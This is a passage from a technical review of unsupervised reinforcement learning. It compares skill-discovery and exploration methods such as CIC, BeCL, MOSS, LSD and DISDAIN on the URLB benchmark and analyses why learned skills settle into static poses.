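Laskin and colleagues pretrained CIC and URLB's eight methods for 2 million steps and fine-tuned each with ten seeds per task, for a total of 120 runs per method. CIC had an interquartile mean score of 0.77. ProtoRL and APT scored 0.65, RND 0.61, Disagreement 0.51, APS 0.43, ICM 0.41, DIAYN 0.40 and SMM 0.25. CIC scored 18% higher than ProtoRL and APT, the next best methods, and 79% higher than APS, the next best skill-learning method.

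These statistics leave out the agent without pretraining, but its mean, calculated from the per-task scores, is 0.49. APS (0.46), DIAYN (0.44) and SMM (0.35) all have lower means, so on average the older skill-learning methods did worse than no pretraining. CIC's mean is 0.76.

CIC had the highest score on nine of the twelve tasks, including all four on Walker and all four on the Jaco arm. The Jaco result is more surprising, because DIAYN averaged a return of only 31 there, compared with 100 for the agent without pretraining and 150 for CIC. On Quadruped, CIC led only on the run task, and APT had a higher average over the four tasks (696 against 646).

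### Is CIC a skill-learning method?

CIC rewards its policy only for varied transitions. Maximising the mutual information directly would also reward transitions that fit the current skill. Laskin and colleagues chose this design after adding several skill-dependent terms to the entropy reward and comparing the results. The table shows the normalised scores after fine-tuning.

| Term added to the entropy reward | Walker | Quadruped | Mean |
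|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The discriminator's uncertainty | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Similarity between transition and skill | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| The discriminator's score | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

Each mean comes from 24 runs, with three seeds on each of eight tasks, so small differences could easily be noise. The discriminator's score made almost no difference on Walker, but performance on Quadruped dropped from 0.74 to 0.44, which seems too large to be noise. The test didn't include Jaco.

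A second test supports the opposite conclusion. Laskin and colleagues trained CIC on Quadruped without the contrastive loss and tracked during pretraining how much reward the policy would have earned on the stand task. The policy collapsed, and it also collapsed when they kept the contrastive loss but used only the discriminator as the reward. This test also used three seeds, but covered only one task.

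CIC is arguably competence-based because it learns its embedding by matching skills to transitions, and it fails without that embedding. Laskin and colleagues suggest that the contrastive loss places similar behaviours close together, so the agent can increase its intrinsic reward only by behaving differently. The policy also takes a skill as input, and the choice of skill substantially affected task reward before fine-tuning.

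Yang, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead count CIC as data-based in *Behavior Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. They point out that the published conference version of CIC has two possible rewards, one with the contrastive term and one without, and that the one without gave the best results. That reward does not depend on the skill, so a policy could ignore its skill input without directly losing any reward. Laskin and colleagues nearly agree, describing CIC as "effectively a skill-conditioned APT agent with a contrastive discriminator".

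Yang and colleagues also compared methods in a two-dimensional maze. CIC's agent covered the whole maze, but the paths of its different skills were mixed together, and the estimated mutual information between states and skills was much lower for CIC than for the other skill-learning methods. Yang and colleagues explain that a state's nearest neighbours often come from the same skill, so CIC's reward pushes a skill's own states apart. This would raise $H(\tau \mid z)$, which the objective is supposed to lower. However, every method in the maze had ten discrete skills, a very different setting from the one CIC was designed for.

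It is also sometimes unclear which version of the method "CIC" refers to. *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) notes that an earlier version included the contrastive term in the reward, while the released code uses it only to train the embedding.

The data-based reading of CIC seems better for choosing a policy's intrinsic reward. The collapse shows that the entropy reward needs a good embedding, but the embedding doesn't have to come from skills. APT learns its embedding without skills and scored 872 on Quadruped stand, where CIC scored 761. CIC is decent evidence that skills are useful for learning an embedding, but it gives little support to rewarding agents for being distinguishable.

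### BeCL: a reward that depends on the skill

Yang and colleagues wanted to keep skills in the reward while avoiding a known weakness of DIAYN, whose reward stops growing once the discriminator can recognise every skill. Their method, Behavior Contrastive Learning (BeCL), runs the same skill twice, takes one state from each run, and maximises the mutual information between the two states. They assume that both states carry the same information about the skill, which gives

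$$I(S_1;S_2) = I(S;Z) + I(S_1;S_2 \mid Z).$$

The first term is DIAYN's objective. The second measures how much the two states have in common beyond what the skill explains. Yang and colleagues argue that if the two runs matched perfectly, the total would equal the state entropy $H(S)$, so maximizing it would also encourage exploration.

This argument seems to have a gap. Two separate runs of a skill normally share only the skill, so once we know the skill, a state from one run gives no further information about a state from the other. The second term is then zero, and the total cannot exceed $H(Z)$, which is also the upper limit for DIAYN. Two independent runs would always give matching states only if each skill stayed in a single state.

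The reward that the agent actually receives may explain BeCL's results better than the theory does:

$$r(s_1) = \frac{\exp\big(f(s_1)^\top f(s_2)/\kappa\big)}{\exp\big(f(s_1)^\top f(s_2)/\kappa\big) + \sum_j \exp\big(f(s_1)^\top f(s_j)/\kappa\big)}.$$

The encoder $f$ turns each state into a vector of length 1. The states $s_1$ and $s_2$ come from the same skill, the states $s_j$ come from other skills, and $\kappa$ is a temperature of 0.5. If $s_1$ has a similarity of 0.9 to $s_2$ and 0.1 to each of three states from other skills, the reward is about 0.62. If its similarity to those three states falls to $-0.5$, the reward rises to about 0.85. An observer could tell the skills apart in both cases, but BeCL gives a higher reward when they are further apart in the embedding.

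BeCL and CIC effectively tied in the same experiment, with IQMs of 75.38% and 75.18% over ten seeds per task. The comparison is a little unfair to BeCL because it fine-tunes a randomly chosen skill, whereas CIC searches for a good one. Yang and colleagues found that some of BeCL's skills adapted noticeably worse than others on Quadruped, so a search would probably have helped.

BeCL scored highest on all four Quadruped tasks, with 727 on jump, 535 on run, 875 on stand and 743 on walk. CIC did better on Walker and Jaco, but BeCL's average return on Jaco was still 135, compared with 18 for DIAYN in the same experiment. BeCL has the same number of skills, skill length and learning algorithm as DIAYN in URLB, so the improvement must come mostly from the reward and its encoder, not from a larger skill space. This is better evidence for competence-based objectives than CIC's result, because BeCL's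 reward, unlike CIC's, depends on the skill. It also makes it unlikely that skill-dependent rewards always fail on a robot arm.

### Seeking surprise in half of each episode and avoiding it in the other

Zhao and colleagues changed CIC in a different way. They define surprise as the entropy of transitions, which CIC always tries to raise. Earlier researchers had proposed lowering it instead, for environments where outside events keep disturbing the agent and it has to gain control to keep things predictable. Since an agent may not know which kind of environment it is in, their method, Mixture of Surprises (MOSS), trains for both:

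$$r_{\text{MOSS}} = \begin{cases} \;\;\,r_{\text{CIC}} & \text{in the first half of the episode,} \\ -r_{\text{CIC}} & \text{in the second half.} \end{cases}$$

The 64 skill numbers lie between 0 and 1 in the first half and between $-1$ and 0 in the second, so one network can learn both kinds of behaviour and keep them separate. When Zhao and colleagues used the same range for both halves, performance on Walker dropped. They classify MOSS as competence-based, although the skill determines only the sign of the reward.

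Over 12 seeds per task, MOSS's interquartile mean was 6% higher than CIC's. Nearly all of the gain came from Quadruped, where the average return rose from 524 with CIC to 676 with MOSS. The average return rose from 783 to 791 on Walker and from 145 to 150 on Jaco.

It isn't clear why avoiding surprise should help on URLB, and Zhao and colleagues don't isolate the cause. The simulations are deterministic and nothing disturbs the agent, so the original motivation doesn't apply. Avoiding surprise all the time did poorly on Walker, and seeking it for 60 or 70% of each episode did better on Walker's flip and run tasks than an even split. On Quadruped, the surprise-avoiding skills were nearly useless before fine-tuning, with a return of 110 on stand, against 767 for the surprise-seeking ones. CIC's skills scored 493 on the same test, so spending half of training on avoiding surprise came with better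 surprise-seeking skills.

*A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* tested the motivation for MOSS more directly by adding random noise to 30% of the agent's actions on Walker. CIC's performance fell, while MOSS's barely changed. The mixture may well be useful in noisier environments, though that can't explain MOSS's lead on the standard benchmark.

### From pixels, the world model mattered most

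All these scores come from agents that receive coordinates. For agents that receive images, the big improvement came when Rajeswar and colleagues replaced the learning algorithm with DreamerV2. DreamerV2 learns a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. The agent can then practise on predicted sequences without acting in the environment.

A pretrained world model is also more useful for fine-tuning than an actor and critic trained on the intrinsic reward, because a model of how the body moves applies equally well to the new task. During fine-tuning, the agent learns to predict the task reward and combines those predictions with the model it already has.

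Because the experiments change one component at a time, or nearly so, readers can estimate what each one contributed. Plan2Explore is a version of the Disagreement reward for world-model agents.

| Agent, learning from pixels | Pretraining reward | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ-v2, no world model | None | 17.66% |
| DreamerV2 | None | 28.16% |
| DrQ-v2, no world model | Disagreement | 39.0% |
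| DreamerV2 | Plan2Explore | 76.59% |
| The same, with selective fine-tuning | Plan2Explore | 83.07% |
| The same, with planning as well | Plan2Explore | 88.86% |
| The same, with a different reward | Latent Bayesian Surprise | 93.59% |

Switching from a model-free agent to a world-model agent, with a similar kind of reward, added about 38 points. Selective fine-tuning added 6 and planning another 6. Replacing Plan2Explore with Latent Bayesian Surprise (LBS), another knowledge-based reward, added 5. Pretraining raised the score by 21 points without a world model and by 48 with one. The intrinsic reward therefore mattered, but the choice between two good ones mattered much less than how the agent used the data.

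Selective fine-tuning always keeps the world model and discards the critic. It keeps the actor on Walker and Quadruped but discards it on Jaco. Rajeswar and colleagues tested the components separately and found that a pretrained critic consistently made results worse, while a pretrained actor helped a lot on Quadruped and hurt on Jaco. They suggest that Jaco's rewards are confined to particular places, and an actor that has learned to keep moving away from its starting position may miss them. This supports the suspicion that carrying pretrained networks into fine-tuning caused some of the worse performance after long pretraining in the 2021 results. It also means someone has to know what kind of reward a task has before deciding whether to keep the actor.

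The planner, Dyna-MPC, samples sequences of actions, some from the actor and some at random, and predicts where each would lead. It keeps the sequences with the highest predicted return, samples new ones close to them, and repeats this several times before acting. Planning raised the average score for each body.

Rajeswar and colleagues also pretrained the world-model agent with seven intrinsic rewards and with random actions. Every family of rewards improved with longer pretraining, unlike in 2021. Knowledge-based and data-based rewards did better on Walker and Quadruped, while random actions and the competence-based rewards (DIAYN and APS) did better on Jaco. The skill-learning methods had done worst on Jaco in URLB, so their problem there was probably not a lack of useful data. But random actions were also among the best on Jaco, so the result doesn't strongly support skill learning.

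### The best scores so far, and whether they are comparable

The next table puts the main results on one scale. Each value is the mean across tasks of a method's return divided by URLB's reference score for that task, so the values differ slightly from the IQMs above.

| Method | Input | Results from | Walker | Quadruped | Jaco | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | States | Laskin and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
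| APT | States | Laskin and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| CIC | States | Laskin and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| CIC | States | Yang and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| BeCL | States | Yang and colleagues | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| CIC | States | Zhao and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| MOSS | States | Zhao and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
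| LBS with world model and planning | Pixels | Rajeswar and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

From states, MOSS has the highest average here, at 0.79. Scores for the same method vary between papers, so the main comparison should be with the CIC run in the same paper. *Exploratory Diffusion Model for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced EDP, which explores with a diffusion model, a type of network that generates data by removing noise step by step. The paper claims the best results on Quadruped and Jaco, and first place on more tasks than any other method. EDP may therefore be the current leader from states, but the claim covers sixteen tasks, including four added for Hopper, a one-legged body. An average over all sixteen would not be comparable with the averages above. On the Hopper tasks, for instance, DIAYN scored between 0.5 and 11, while RND scored between 83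 and 267.

Rajeswar and colleagues report the highest score from pixels, 93.59%. They appear to have divided their method's scores by those of their own DreamerV2 agent after 2 million steps of task training, because that reproduces their figure almost exactly. Dividing by URLB's reference scores instead gives about 95%.

The pixel version is close to solved by URLB's standard, a normalised score near 1. The world-model agent matches or nearly matches the reference on most tasks, but it reaches only about 75% on Walker run and 72% on Quadruped run. Rajeswar and colleagues call their performance near-optimal and say the field needs new benchmarks. The state version is further from solved, with scores of about 0.8. Coordinates are unlikely to be harder to learn from than images, so the gap probably arises because CIC, BeCL and MOSS all kept DDPG, as URLB prescribes, while the pixel result came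 from a much stronger learner.

A reward's rank can evidently change with the learner as well as with the body. The best pixel system used LBS as its reward, yet in the 2025 diffusion paper LBS averaged only 428 on Walker and 309 on Quadruped, against 606 and 599 for RND. On Jaco, LBS scored higher than RND, 147 to 105. The scores in that paper look like those of model-free agents learning from states.

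Protocols have kept changing. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) still builds on CIC and its successor ComSD because of their URLB results, and it puts the contrastive term back into the reward. But it adds labels that a simulated human gives to the agent's behaviour, and it replaces DDPG with TD3, a related algorithm, combined with a critic that predicts a distribution of returns. The experiments use bodies that include Cheetah and Hopper, and the paper reports how likely its method is to beat each competing method on a randomly chosen task. That probability can show which method did better in that experiment, but it can't be compared with an IQM of 0.77.

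## Why skills can settle into static poses: theory and controlled tests

DIAYN tends to learn frozen poses on URLB's Walker and Quadruped, whereas CIC learns to move. A pose satisfies DIAYN's objective because the discriminator can recognise it, but holding still teaches an agent little about walking or jumping. Researchers have attributed the poses to the objective, the discriminator's errors in unfamiliar states, the small number of skills and the rules of the simulator. All four could contribute, and few experiments separate their effects.

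### Four skills in a grid of a hundred cells

In *CIC*, Laskin and colleagues use a toy example to show that an agent can maximise mutual information while barely moving. The agent lives in a grid of 10 × 10 cells and has four skills, which it draws equally often. Suppose each skill takes it to a different neighbouring cell and stays there. Leaving aside the starting cell, which all four skills share, the agent's cell now reveals the skill with certainty, so $H(z \mid s) = 0$ and

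$$I(s;z) = H(z) - H(z \mid s) = \log 4 - 0 \approx 1.39.$$

With four skills, mutual information can't go any higher, yet the agent never visits the other 96 cells.

A very different policy gets exactly the same value. Divide the grid into four blocks of 25 cells and let each skill wander evenly over its own block. The state-entropy form then gives

$$I(s;z) = H(s) - H(s \mid z) = \log 100 - \log 25 = \log 4.$$

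This agent visits the whole grid but scores no higher for it, so switching from one form of mutual information to the other doesn't solve the problem. Laskin and colleagues point out that an agent maximising $H(s)$ will probably explore widely at first but can still settle on four neighbouring cells once its discriminator is accurate.

With 100 skills, the maximum rises to $\log 100$, or about 4.61, and the agent can reach it only by giving every skill its own cell, which means visiting all of them. Laskin and colleagues see a different problem with such an agent, which is that it would simply have memorised the grid. They add that this had not happened in practice because existing methods had few skills compared with the number of states.

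Adding skills is a less reliable way to prevent static poses than it appears to be in the grid. Unlike positions on a grid, a simulated body's joints can take any angle within their range, so a hundred skills could settle into a hundred slightly different poses.

### Small differences earn as much as large ones

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, trace the problem to a basic property of mutual information, which is that it doesn't depend on scale. Suppose we multiply every coordinate of a $d$-dimensional state by a positive number $c$. Writing $h$ for the entropy of a continuous variable, both entropies change by the same amount, which cancels:

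$$I(cS;Z) = \big[h(S) + d\log c\big] - \big[h(S \mid Z) + d\log c\big] = I(S;Z).$$

If an agent's skills lead to places a metre apart, shrinking every distance a thousandfold would put those places a millimetre apart without changing the mutual information.

The random variation within each skill must also shrink for mutual information to stay the same. If the skills move closer together while their randomness stays the same size, they begin to overlap, and mutual information falls. Noise therefore gives the agent some reason to spread its skills out, but only until they stop overlapping, because moving them further apart doesn't increase mutual information.

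Park and colleagues illustrate this with a version of DIAYN whose skills are continuous vectors. Up to a constant, its reward is

$$r = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - \mu(s)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu$ is a network that guesses the skill from the state. On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, $\mu$ can simply read off the joint angles. If it multiplies an angle by 100, a difference of 0.01 radians (about half a degree) is enough to signal a difference of 1 in the skill. Walking in different directions could earn just as much, but the agent would have to learn to walk first. Park and colleagues call the poses a "lower-hanging fruit", and this is an important part of their argument. The mathematics shows only that poses are among the best solutions. To explain why agents end up with them, we also need the assumption that poses are easier to learn.

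Their remedy, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), pays for distance. It starts from Variational Intrinsic Control (VIC), an earlier method that tries to recognise a skill from the first and last states of a run, $s_0$ and $s_T$. Park and colleagues let a network $\phi$ turn each state into a vector and use the change in that vector as the guess. Expanding the square gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z - (\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))\rVert^2 = (\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^\top z \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)\rVert^2 \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2.$$

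The first term on the right rewards the agent for moving in the direction that the skill specifies. The second penalises long moves in the space of $\phi$, and the last is constant on average. LSD keeps only the first term. On its own, this would be easy to exploit, because $\phi$ could output huge numbers for tiny movements, so LSD also requires that

$$\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(y)\rVert \le \lVert x - y\rVert \quad \text{for all states } x \text{ and } y.$$

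This is a Lipschitz constraint, a limit on how fast a function can change. Two states that lie 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.1 in $\phi$, so the agent has to change its state a lot to get a large total reward. That total is the sum of the rewards for each step, $(\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t))^\top z$, which an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise. LSD has the same components as DIAYN and no extra settings to tune.

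Park and colleagues compared LSD with six other skill-learning methods on Ant, repeating each experiment eight times. LSD's agent travelled far from its starting point in almost every direction. Of the others, only IBOL also learned to travel without hand-picked inputs, and it first trains a separate low-level policy to make remote states easier to reach. With DIAYN, APS and the other three, the agent settled into static postures, even when the skill had five dimensions instead of two. Park and colleagues also divided the floor into 1 × 1 squares and counted how many squares 200 random trajectories entered. LSD covered the most squares on both Ant and Humanoid, a two-legged body.

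The result for APS is surprising because APS adds a particle reward for spreading out across states. Park and colleagues conclude that such a bonus isn't enough to produce large, consistent movements. APS could still increase its entropy by varying joint angles, which would be easier than moving across the floor.

Rewarding distance makes the choice of distance metric important. If we recorded Ant's position in millimetres instead of metres, a step forward would count a thousand times more relative to a bent knee. This would greatly change LSD's objective but leave mutual information the same. Park and colleagues normalise the state's dimensions to reduce this effect. They also warn that LSD may not find dynamic behaviour from pixels, where the distance between two images is a poor measure of how far the body has moved.

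In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) still describe static behaviour as a known risk of maximising mutual information. They add that ordinary distance can mislead even when the agent receives coordinates, because a standing robot and a fallen one at the same spot may have similar coordinates. Some methods, including METRA, therefore measure distance by the number of steps needed to get from one state to another.

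### Unfamiliar states earn too little

The arguments so far would apply even to a perfect discriminator. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (Strouse, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) describes another problem, caused by the discriminator's limited training data. The discriminator learns from states the agent has already visited, so it will probably predict the skill poorly in a new state. The agent then receives a low reward, even if its skills would be easy to tell apart there after a little more training.

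DIAYN gives full reward for a familiar pose that the discriminator recognises, but a new state may earn zero or negative reward. The policy therefore learns to hold the familiar pose, and the discriminator never gets the data it would need to improve. Strouse and colleagues call this pessimistic exploration.

The true mutual information may be high in the new region even though the variational bound on it is low. DIAYN trains its policy to maximise the current bound and does not reward it for helping to tighten that bound.

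Strouse and colleagues separate two reasons for a low reward. The skills may really overlap, in which case the policy should change, or the discriminator may lack data, in which case the agent should visit the state more often. Their method, DISDAIN, trains $N$ discriminators and adds a bonus for disagreement between them:

$$r_{\text{DISDAIN}} = H\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(z \mid s)\Big] - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big[q_i(z \mid s)\big].$$

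The bonus is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the predictions. For example, if one discriminator gives two skills probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction is 0.5 and 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. Each prediction on its own has an entropy of 0.33, so the bonus is about 0.37. If both discriminators predict 0.5 and 0.5 because the skills overlap, the bonus is 0. It also falls to 0 once both have seen enough data to agree.

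Strouse and colleagues first tested DISDAIN in Four Rooms, a grid world with 104 cells. The agent starts in a corner and has 20 steps per episode, enough to reach all but one cell, so it could learn at most 103 distinct skills. They gave the agent 128 to choose from. They estimated how many it had learned as $2^{\bar r}$, where $\bar r$ is the average skill reward in bits, so an average of 5 bits would correspond to 32 skills.

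Without a bonus, agents never learned more than 30 skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, with around 90 in the best runs. These results are from the best 10 of 20 seeds for each method, so a typical run may have done worse. Training two discriminators without rewarding disagreement helped only a little.

In Four Rooms, a much simpler bonus of $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$ worked about as well, where $n(s)$ is the number of times a skill has ended in state $s$. The experiment is good evidence that skill learning needs help with exploration, but it doesn't show that this help should come from discriminator disagreement.

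The case for using disagreement comes from a second experiment on 57 Atari games, with 64 skills of 20 steps each and images as input. Counting visits isn't practical there, so Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN with RND, one of URLB's knowledge-based rewards. DISDAIN increased the number of skills learned across the games, while RND did not. Once the RND bonus was about as large as the skill reward, it made skill learning worse, and its best weight was close to zero. They suggest this is because RND suits a fixed task reward, whereas a skill reward keeps changing as the discriminator learns.

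The disagreement bonus can run out before every skill has explored. *Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) describes several skills stuck in one corner of a maze. If one skill visits a new area often enough, the discriminators' predictions there converge, and the other skills get less reward for following. DISDAIN can therefore help the agent as a whole explore while leaving most of its skills where they were. It still produced a large gain in Four Rooms, but this weakness could matter more in environments where new areas are harder to reach. *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions* (2022) adopts the bonus for a method that learns skills from recorded movements, and describes pessimistic exploration as a "dead loop".

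Campos and colleagues (2020) avoid the loop in a different way with Explore, Discover and Learn (EDL), which Park and colleagues describe and test. EDL first explores, using SMM to spread the agent across states, and then sorts the states it found into skills, so a discriminator's errors can't discourage exploration. But EDL can't turn states it never reached into skills, and on Ant its exploration phase covered less ground than LSD. EDL was also among the methods that learned static postures there, so removing the discriminator from exploration wasn't enough to make Ant walk.

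Neither DISDAIN experiment used a simulated body with joints. The baseline's discriminator also saw only the last state of each skill, unlike the one in URLB's DIAYN. The closest test on URLB's bodies is in *CIC*, where adding discriminator uncertainty to the reward barely changed the average score. This is weak evidence about DIAYN, though, because CIC doesn't reward skills for being recognizable, so there was no pessimism for the added term to correct.

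### What changes when a fall ends the episode

Eysenbach and colleagues reported varied behaviour from DIAYN in OpenAI Gym, an older collection of environments, but DIAYN did badly in much of URLB. Laskin and colleagues suspected that the difference came from how episodes end. In Gym, an episode stops when the agent loses its balance. URLB runs on DeepMind Control, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, so an agent that falls over can lie on the floor for the rest of the episode.

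To test this, Laskin and colleagues trained three agents on the one-legged Hopper in both collections. One used DIAYN's reward, one used ICM's, and the third received a reward of 1 at every step. None received the task reward, but the researchers measured how much of it each would have earned.

In Gym, the constant reward did best, and DIAYN did better than ICM. In DeepMind Control, DIAYN and the constant reward both ended near zero, while ICM did not.

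A constant reward can teach an agent to balance because falling cuts off the supply. With a discount factor $\gamma$, an agent that stays up for $T$ steps collects

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} = \frac{1 - \gamma^T}{1 - \gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this total is about 18 if the agent falls after 20 steps and about 100 if it lasts for 1,000. Ending episodes when the agent falls therefore favours standing, even though the reward at each step doesn't depend on what the agent does. If every episode lasts 1,000 steps, all behaviours earn the same total, so the agent has nothing to learn from.

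DIAYN gets the same help in Gym. Its reward, $\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$, is positive whenever the discriminator does better than chance, so a longer episode usually earns more. Without the constant $-\log p(z)$, the reward would never be above zero, and the agent could do better by falling over quickly. In an episode of fixed length, the constant adds the same amount to every behaviour, so it doesn't affect what the agent learns.

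The experiment is strong evidence that Gym's rule for ending episodes gives agents information about the task. Comparisons of skill-learning methods in Gym should include a constant-reward agent. Without one, it is easy to credit the intrinsic reward for balance that agents learned from the ending rule.

Task reward is much weaker evidence about variety. Laskin and colleagues treat it as a loose measure of how diverse an agent's behaviour is, and conclude that DIAYN learns diverse behaviours in Gym but not in DeepMind Control. But the agent with the highest score in Gym had only learned to stand and balance, so a high score there doesn't require variety. Gym's standard Hopper task gives a bonus for every step the agent stays upright, which probably explains much of the top score of about 1,000.

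The DeepMind Control scores are hard to interpret for the opposite reason. The highest return any of the three agents reached was about 3 out of 1,000. ICM did better than the other two, but a return of 3 is little evidence that it had learned to hop. The two Hoppers also have different task rewards, so switching the ending rule on and off for the same body would have been a cleaner test.

Early termination also can't fully explain static skills. It rules out lying on the floor, but an agent can hold many different standing poses without falling.

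### Small skill spaces and poses on the ground

In the appendix of *URLB*, Laskin and colleagues hypothesize that static poses result from combining fixed-length episodes with a small number of skills. Researchers keep skill spaces small because a discriminator is easier to train when it has few skills to tell apart. In Gym, they argue, a few skills are enough because the agent has to stay balanced, which limits its behaviours. With fixed-length episodes the agent can do many more things, and if it has only a few skills, the easiest ones to classify are probably different ways of lying on the ground. They suggest that more powerful discriminators would help.

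The hypothesis seems plausible, but the small number of skills can't fully explain the static poses, since sixteen skills could also be sixteen ways of walking. An untrained agent falls over and stays down, so most of its early data comes from the ground, and the discriminator first becomes accurate there. Pessimistic exploration would then discourage the agent from getting up. The number of skills would matter because a few poses on the ground are enough to earn all the available reward.

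In *CIC*, Laskin and colleagues varied the number of skill dimensions and measured the task reward of randomly drawn skills before any fine-tuning. CIC did poorly with fewer than about 10 dimensions and best with 64. They take this as support for the hypothesis and suggest that CIC is no better than older methods such as DIAYN when the skill space is small.

This shows that skill dimension matters for CIC, but CIC is not well suited to testing an idea about DIAYN. Its policy gets no reward for being recognisable, so it can't get its full reward by holding a few recognisable poses. Skill dimension affects CIC indirectly, through the embedding that its contrastive loss learns and through the extra input to the policy. A larger skill may improve the embedding without affecting the problem that the URLB hypothesis describes.

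The direct test would be to run DIAYN on URLB's bodies with more skills. URLB used 16, whereas *CIC* lists 128 for the original method. More skills may not be enough, however, because agents in Four Rooms learned fewer than 30 of the 128 available to them without a bonus. Strouse and colleagues also cite Achiam and colleagues (2018), who found that methods like DIAYN can struggle to learn many skills and proposed increasing the number gradually.

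Park and colleagues' experiment with five-dimensional skills looks like another counterexample, since their agents still held static poses. But a continuous skill can carry less information than its endless range of values suggests. If skills follow a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions and the discriminator assumes a variance of 1, as in their analysis of DIAYN, the bound becomes

$$I(s;z) \ge \frac{d}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - \mu(s)\rVert^2.$$

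The right-hand side can't exceed $d/2$. With five dimensions that is 2.5, about as much as an agent could get from 12 perfectly distinguishable skills, because $e^{2.5} \approx 12$. By this measure, the five-dimensional skill space was no larger than URLB's 16 skills, so we can't tell from the experiment what a much larger one would do.

BeCL challenges the hypothesis more strongly because it matched CIC's average score with only 16 skills. A small skill space evidently doesn't prevent good results when the reward keeps growing as skills move apart. This suggests that the reward is the more important problem, though more skills might still help DIAYN.

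### Evidence from changing the discriminator's input

Park and colleagues also tried a variation on Ant that helps to separate the remaining explanations. They gave DIAYN's discriminator only the body's horizontal position and hid that position from the policy. DIAYN then learned to travel, though not as far as LSD.

The discriminator in this version still learns only from places the agent has visited, so it should still guess badly in new ones. Yet on Ant, the agent moved away from its starting point once joint angles no longer counted. This suggests that pessimism wasn't the main obstacle, and that DIAYN held poses mainly because they made its skills easy to recognise. The test doesn't fully isolate this cause, because hiding the position from the policy also encourages the agent to act the same way everywhere, which probably makes steady walking easier to learn.

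Scale invariance alone doesn't predict this result either, because the agent could in principle have earned the same reward by stopping at positions a millimetre apart. Such positions would be hard to hold with a body that moves somewhat randomly, and walking away in different directions may well be simpler. Which differences an agent learns by maximising mutual information depends on its body, the noise and the discriminator's inputs.

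The best-supported explanation for static poses on simulated bodies is therefore that DIAYN rewards recognisable states and that poses are the easiest way to produce them. Pessimistic exploration is supported by more careful experiments, but these used a grid world and Atari games. It could still be a large part of the problem on Walker, where the agent has to get off the ground before it can do anything useful. Running DIAYN on Walker with and without the disagreement bonus, at several numbers of skills, would test both the pessimism and small-skill-space hypotheses.

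## Behaviours observed during reward-free training

Agents have developed frozen poses and other behaviours before receiving any task reward. Researchers have studied these behaviours by watching the agents, measuring how many states they visit, and scoring recordings of them with several intrinsic objectives. The results don't always match URLB's ranking, in which curiosity and state-coverage methods did best on average. When a body is free to travel, skill-learning methods that reward distance have covered more ground than those methods.

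### What DIAYN's and CIC's skills looked like

The claim that DIAYN freezes on URLB's bodies comes from a set of images in *CIC*. Laskin and colleagues compared DIAYN's and CIC's skills on Walker and Quadruped by eye. They report that all of DIAYN's skills got stuck in fixed poses while CIC's kept moving, though they concede that this is hard to see in still pictures. They don't report how much each skill moved, although average joint speed would have been easy to record and would have shown how many skills were still.

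In *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (2021), Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues used the phrase "yoga poses" for some of the policies found by their own algorithm, which has no discriminator. Laskin and colleagues say their images confirm an earlier finding about DIAYN from that paper, but Zahavy and colleagues did not run DIAYN.

Their algorithm builds a set of policies one at a time. It assumes that every task reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state. If $\psi^i$ is the vector of features that policy $i$ encounters on average, its value on a task with weights $w$ is $\psi^i \cdot w$. The algorithm looks for the task on which even the best policy so far does badly,

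$$\min_{\lVert w\rVert \le 1}\; \max_i \; \psi^i \cdot w,$$

then trains a new policy on that task and adds it to the set. On six bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, the features were the positions and velocities of the body. Cheetah, Hopper and Walker learned several ways of moving, along with various postures.

If the weights favour a particular joint angle, the agent does best by reaching that angle and holding it. Static poses can therefore appear without a mutual-information objective, so the result is weak evidence about DIAYN.

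The claim about DIAYN is still probably right, because the LSD experiments also found static postures on Ant and measured floor coverage. But for Walker and Quadruped, the evidence is a single visual inspection.

DIAYN behaved very differently in OpenAI Gym, where Eysenbach and colleagues found skills that ran forward on half-cheetah (a two-legged body that moves in a plane) and Hopper, some fast enough to earn a large task reward. Other skills ran backward and scored much worse than a random policy. Hopper may have stayed upright because its episodes end after a fall. Half-cheetah's episodes have a fixed length, so early termination can't explain why it ran.

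Eysenbach and colleagues report skills that moved the ant in different directions, mostly along arcs, which seems to conflict with the static postures in the LSD experiments. The two groups may have used different versions of Ant, and their versions of DIAYN also differed. An arc can also be a short shuffle or a long run, so the two findings are hard to compare without knowing how far the ant travelled.

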